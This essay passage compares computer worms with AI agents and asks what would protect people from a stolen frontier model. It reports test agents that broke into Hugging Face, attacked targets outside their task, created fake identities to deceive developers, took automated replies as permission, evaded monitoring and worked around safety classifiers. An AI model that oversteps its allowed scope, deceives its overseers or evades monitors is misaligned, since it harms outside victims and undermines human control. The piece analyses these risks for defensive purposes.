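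The worm's makers have lost control of the code, though perhaps willingly. On 12 May 2026 a full version of the worm appeared on GitHub. Akamai could not confirm that it was identical to the version from the day before, but it contained advice for future operators, which suggests that the makers expected other people to use it. Unit 42 soon saw copycats and warned that they would make it harder to tell who was behind later attacks. The makers may have published the code for that reason, to avoid being identified.

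Arrests also achieve less when a worm's code is public. In August, Australian police charged two men as alleged principal participants in TeamPCP, and the FBI called one of them its leader (Information Age, *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate*). That month's ChainDrop outbreak used a variant of the worm and affected more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers, according to Microsoft. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September researchers found a known version of Shai-Hulud in four new package releases. Anyone with a copy of the code could have been responsible.

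### Limits that makers built in

Makers of all three programs included some limits on where or how long they would run.

| Limit | Program | Probable purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a Ukrainian keyboard | First version of Conficker | To avoid breaking local laws | The next version, five weeks later, had no such check |
| Stop if the system language is Russian | Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | To avoid victims in Russia | Unknown, but anyone with the code can remove it |
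| Avoid certain internet addresses, including the US Defense Department's | Mirai | To avoid provoking the American authorities | At least one variant dropped the Defense Department from the list |
| Remove itself on 3 May 2009 | Last version of Conficker | To end a rental | It removed itself but left an older version running |

The first three limits mainly protected the makers, and anyone who had the code could remove them. The variant that dropped the Defense Department from its exclusion list was probably Kaye's, since the same botnet attacked Lonestar. Mirai's original authors had no way to make him keep the exclusion.

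A country exclusion is also weak evidence of where the makers live. Shai-Hulud spares Russian-language systems, but the two men charged in August are from Western Australia. The makers might have had Russian partners, reused someone else's code or wanted to mislead investigators.

Conficker's expiry date is the clearest example of a limit that worked as designed. Whoever controlled the botnet set the last version of the worm to remove itself on a fixed date, and it did. But *Conficker Summary and Review*, published by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, notes that the network linking the infected computers stayed in place. The expiry ended one use of the botnet, but the victims' computers were still part of it.

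A stop signal that halted every copy would have been more useful, but these cases show little sign of one. Devices infected with Mirai kept searching for new devices to infect while they waited for orders to attack. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but only as a side effect of how the program hid itself, and the device could be infected again if its owner changed nothing.

Shai-Hulud's makers designed the May 2026 version to delete the files in a victim's home folder if the victim cancels the stolen credential. Cancelling a stolen credential is normally one of the first things a victim should do, so victims now risk losing their files when they try to stop the attack.

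### What carries over to AI agents

Most of the criminal agents described earlier ran on machines their operators controlled or rented. An operator who noticed a problem could shut the program down, whereas Conficker's maker would have had to reach millions of strangers' computers to do the same. A large model also can't spread as a worm does, because it is far too big to run on most computers.

A harness is much smaller than a model and can use one that runs elsewhere. If a harness copied itself between computers and used stolen keys to access a hosted model, it would have some of the reach of a worm. The ARTEX agents that Amazon recorded already collected keys for their own use, though there is no sign that they copied themselves. The provider could cancel the keys, much as Conficker's opponents blocked its addresses. If the group ran a stolen model instead, no provider could cut the agents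 off, but they would still depend on the group's servers, which investigators could find and switch off.

Language model agents pose the same problem of reaction time. An ARTEX agent works fast enough to do serious damage before its operator reads a message, though it doesn't multiply like Mirai. Copies also remain in use, as they did after ARTEX's author withdrew it. Model weights would be just as impossible to recall as a worm's code, although they would take longer to copy.

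Agents may be easier than worms for outsiders to take over. Conficker's maker used encryption to keep out false orders, but an agent has to read text from the computers it attacks and may treat some of it as instructions. JADEPUFFER's agent, for example, acted on text that someone had planted for it to find. Worms already exploit agents on victims' computers. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* describes one, SANDWORM_MODE, that takes advantage of how AI coding assistants behave.

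Built-in limits are harder to compare between worms and agents. A worm programmed to check a computer's language setting does so every time it runs, while an agent may ignore a written rule about which systems to avoid. But a worm can apply only the checks its maker thought of. Mirai could not detect that it was crashing routers and slow down, whereas an agent might if its operator had told it to avoid causing damage.

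The same flexibility makes an agent less predictable. Researchers could work out from Conficker's code which addresses it would contact the next day, and its maker had to write a new version each time they blocked it. An agent can change its methods during an attack, as Claude did when it kept revising its tool inside the Mexican water utility. Testing an agent therefore shows less about what it will do later. The test must also be securely contained, since even developers' own agents have escaped from test environments.

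## What would protect others from a stolen frontier model

Suppose a criminal syndicate has secretly copied a frontier model's weights and is running the model on its own servers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, sorts possible thieves into five categories by ability, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Crime syndicates share the middle category with insiders. RAND describes an operation at that level as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million, which would have covered Conti's payroll for nearly seven months. A weaker group could still pay an employee to copy the weights, or buy them from whoever stole them. The categories measure a group's ability to steal a model, so they don't show how carefully it would run one.

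A recent test gives some idea of the capability the syndicate would have. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over its research systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

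AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as a thief would try to do. The test was easier than a real attack because no security staff responded and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But all three models faced the same kind of network, and only the newer two got through it. A lead of one generation could therefore be worth a lot to a criminal, even if free models catch up within months.

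### What comes with the weights

Anthropic's release of one model under two names shows how much of a model's safety can lie outside its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. The two have "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's system automatically rerouted risky Fable requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This rerouting works only on requests that go through Anthropic, so a stolen copy would receive every request itself.

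The table sorts the main safeguards by whether a thief would get them and whether a syndicate would have a selfish reason to want them.

| Safeguard | In the stolen copy? | Selfish reason to keep or rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, but further training can weaken them | None, because they obstruct the work |
| Trained habit of staying within the task | Yes, but further training might weaken it too | Strong, if straying could expose the group |
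| Standing instructions and harness | Only if the thieves took them as well | Strong, after rewriting them |
| Classifiers that block harmful requests | No | None |
| Account checks, bans and staged release | No | Only to keep out informers and people who don't pay |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | No | Some, to see whether the work is succeeding |
| Containment | No | Some, to protect the group's own servers |
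| Power to pause or withdraw the model | No, the developer loses it | Some, to stop an agent that endangers the group |

The refusals trained into the weights do have some effect. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models, despite its looser safeguards. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and many criminal operators already make false claims of this kind. Anthropic also found that safety instructions on its website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The website adds those instructions to each conversation as text, so they would not be part of the stolen weights.

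How well a stolen model's safeguards protect others also depends on which version the thieves take. During training, Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of a model, without safeguards, and uses it for some tests. A group that stole this version would have no refusals to remove. Developers therefore have a reason to guard their test versions at least as closely as the version they release.

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and found that it worked, but further training could undo it. Filtering would be harder for hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

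OpenAI's *Path to Astra* divides the danger from a model like Astra into misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Safeguards against malicious users are useless after a theft, because those users run the servers. A syndicate might still want safeguards against unauthorised actions, as long as it decides what counts as authorised.

### How well the developer did

Developers don't always control their own models, so perfect control is the wrong standard for judging how well a syndicate would control a stolen one. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them.

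In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an internal software store as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later.

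Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had little reason to invent missed warnings, though it could have left some out.

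The agents were running without many of the safeguards that protect customers, because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do. In later tests, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the standard instructions and harness from OpenAI's products, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring after learning from the incident, so it might do worse on a new kind of failure.

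A stolen copy would start out roughly like the models in the July tests, without classifiers, customer instructions or a monitor. The 100-fold difference is encouraging in one respect, because instructions are easy to write and a syndicate could also tell its agents to stay within their task. But OpenAI measured the effect on a model that wasn't supposed to attack any real target, while a syndicate would be telling its model to break into some companies and leave others alone.

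Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test, shut down the models involved and moved their weights into restricted storage. A developer can't do any of this to a stolen copy. OpenAI reported that everything had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. It also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

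OpenAI spent time and money on these measures, and it took them publicly, with a named victim and outside investigators involved. A syndicate would face none of that pressure. It could stop its own agents if it noticed a problem, but nobody else could force it to.

OpenAI's failure wasn't unusual. Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI reports that its agents acted against real people and organisations while it was comparing seven models over 122 runs. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions, AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet without explaining what they could do there. These cases are public because the organisations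 disclosed them. A syndicate would keep its accidents secret, so a lack of reports would be very little evidence that it had none.

### Attacks that nobody requested

After these incidents, AISI tested whether models would attack outsiders unasked. In its simulations, agents were given a security task and could reach imitations of internet services that weren't part of the task. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a target that wasn't listed.

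The 29.2% applies to AISI's scenarios, not to ordinary use. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. That could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it concluded that no real person would suffer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* seems to contradict AISI's finding, because it describes Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both could be right, since a model can break fewer rules across many kinds of task and still do worse in a scenario that gives it an opening for a complicated attack. Astra is also better at hacking, so it will finish some attacks that Sol would start and abandon. Successful attacks matter more to other people than the overall rate of violations. OpenAI later added a caution to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)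 that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission makes a model safer only if someone reads the request and might refuse. Many criminal operators would give much the same answer as the automated reply, and some would switch off such requests altogether.

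### The case that no discipline would apply

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once people have a model's weights, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about open-weight models, but a thief would have the same control over a stolen one.

The best argument for this view is that criminals have disabled or ignored the safeguards built into the products they use. Several operators turned off Claude Code's requests for approval, and the ARTEX operators Check Point studied mostly just asked about progress. People who do this are unlikely to build better safeguards themselves.

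Criminal groups would also have little reason to adopt these controls, because the controls protect outsiders. OpenAI delayed its own research partly to prevent more harm to companies like Hugging Face. A syndicate that did the same would give up income to protect strangers, some of whom it might later want to attack. OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of cooperating agents like those in the July incident and use them for deliberate attacks.

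However, the operators in those cases were using tools they could easily replace. If Anthropic banned an account, the operator could open or steal another, and an ARTEX user who lost a server could rent another the same day. Their carelessness is good evidence of how they treat victims, but weaker evidence of how a syndicate would treat a model it could probably never steal again.

### What self-interest might supply

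A syndicate would have selfish reasons to be more careful, since it would want to keep the theft secret, avoid arrest and hold on to the model. The July incident shows how an uncontrolled agent could threaten all three aims.

OpenAI's agents damaged OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. They disabled OpenAI's software store, later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also left a trail that included the name of an OpenAI server, which Hugging Face found in its own investigation. This embarrassed OpenAI and helped the two companies work out what had happened. If a syndicate's agents left a similar trail, it could lead the police to the servers that held the weights.

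A cautious group would therefore keep the weights separate from the machines it uses for attacks, restrict who could copy them and watch for agents that reached its own systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists similar protections that OpenAI introduced for Astra, including stricter isolation and encryption of the stored weights. The group might also let its agents contact only approved targets, to avoid provoking the Russian police or a powerful government. This would incidentally protect some outsiders, because an agent that could reach only one company's network could not move on to a water utility, but it would not limit what the agent could do to that company.

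A syndicate would be limited in how well it could control its agents. OpenAI's main remedy was to cut its agents off from the internet, but a syndicate's agents need the internet to attack anyone. Secrecy would also make it harder to learn from mistakes, because the logs needed to explain an accident are evidence of a crime. And a group that expected the police to arrive, or free models to catch up, would hurry to use the stolen model.

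Even a group that wants to control a stolen model may be unable to. OpenAI had specialist security staff and missed the problem for weeks, while Conti lost infected computers because somebody forgot to pay a bill. The newest models may also be harder to monitor. In OpenAI's tests, Astra-class models could evade its monitoring when told to. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that monitoring may become harder.

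Rare misbehaviour also adds up over a large campaign. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. The ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign produced 400,791 messages in four days. If a message is comparable to a response, that rate would mean up to 40 such episodes, which the operator would have to find among the other messages.

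So the group would probably adopt some safeguards out of self-interest, mostly around the model and the group's own network. These would most likely benefit people whose injury would cause the group trouble. A small clinic or a grey-market app seller would get almost no protection.

### Whether the group would run the model at all

Both arguments assume that the syndicate would run the model itself. It might not want to, because serving a very large model takes expensive hardware and scarce engineers, while stolen access to a hosted model costs about $60 a month. The syndicate could instead use the weights for extortion, as the thieves of the healthcare company's model did. It could also sell a copy, or give one away to embarrass the developer.

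The best-known leaks so far made the models available for free. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later somebody posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy contained a hidden watermark to help trace it.

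Neither case is much evidence of how a syndicate would behave. The leaks seem to have started with people who had permission to use the models, there is no sign that anyone made money from the leaks, and neither model was the best of its time. A syndicate that had spent $1 million on a theft would want the money back. But the leaks show how little a developer can do once copies are circulating. A watermark might identify the source of a leak and would give thieves another reason to keep their copy private, but it can't recover copies that are already out.

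The thieves would have trouble selling the weights. A buyer would want proof that they were real, because many people in this market sell access to Claude that they don't have. The first buyer could also copy the weights and undercut the seller, so a single rich customer, such as a government, would suit the thieves better than a public sale. Selling access while keeping the weights would keep customers from copying them, but it would make the syndicate a provider. It would have reason to check customers for informers and cut off those who didn't pay, but little reason to ask whom they were attacking.

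This third view is probably right for most ransomware crews. It is less convincing for a rich syndicate that employs engineers, because exclusive use of a model like Astra might earn far more than a quick sale. Even where the view is right, the danger remains, because if the first group sells or leaks the weights, somebody else will run them. The safety of outsiders will then depend on the least careful person with a copy, however cautious the original thieves were.

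At that point protection has to come from the possible victims' own defences. In AISI's test, the Zero Energy network had automated protection on its computers but nobody monitoring it. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, though he also told organisations to reconsider their risks. A bank can pay for such a team, but many of the clinics, small shops and local governments that criminals' agents have already attacked cannot.
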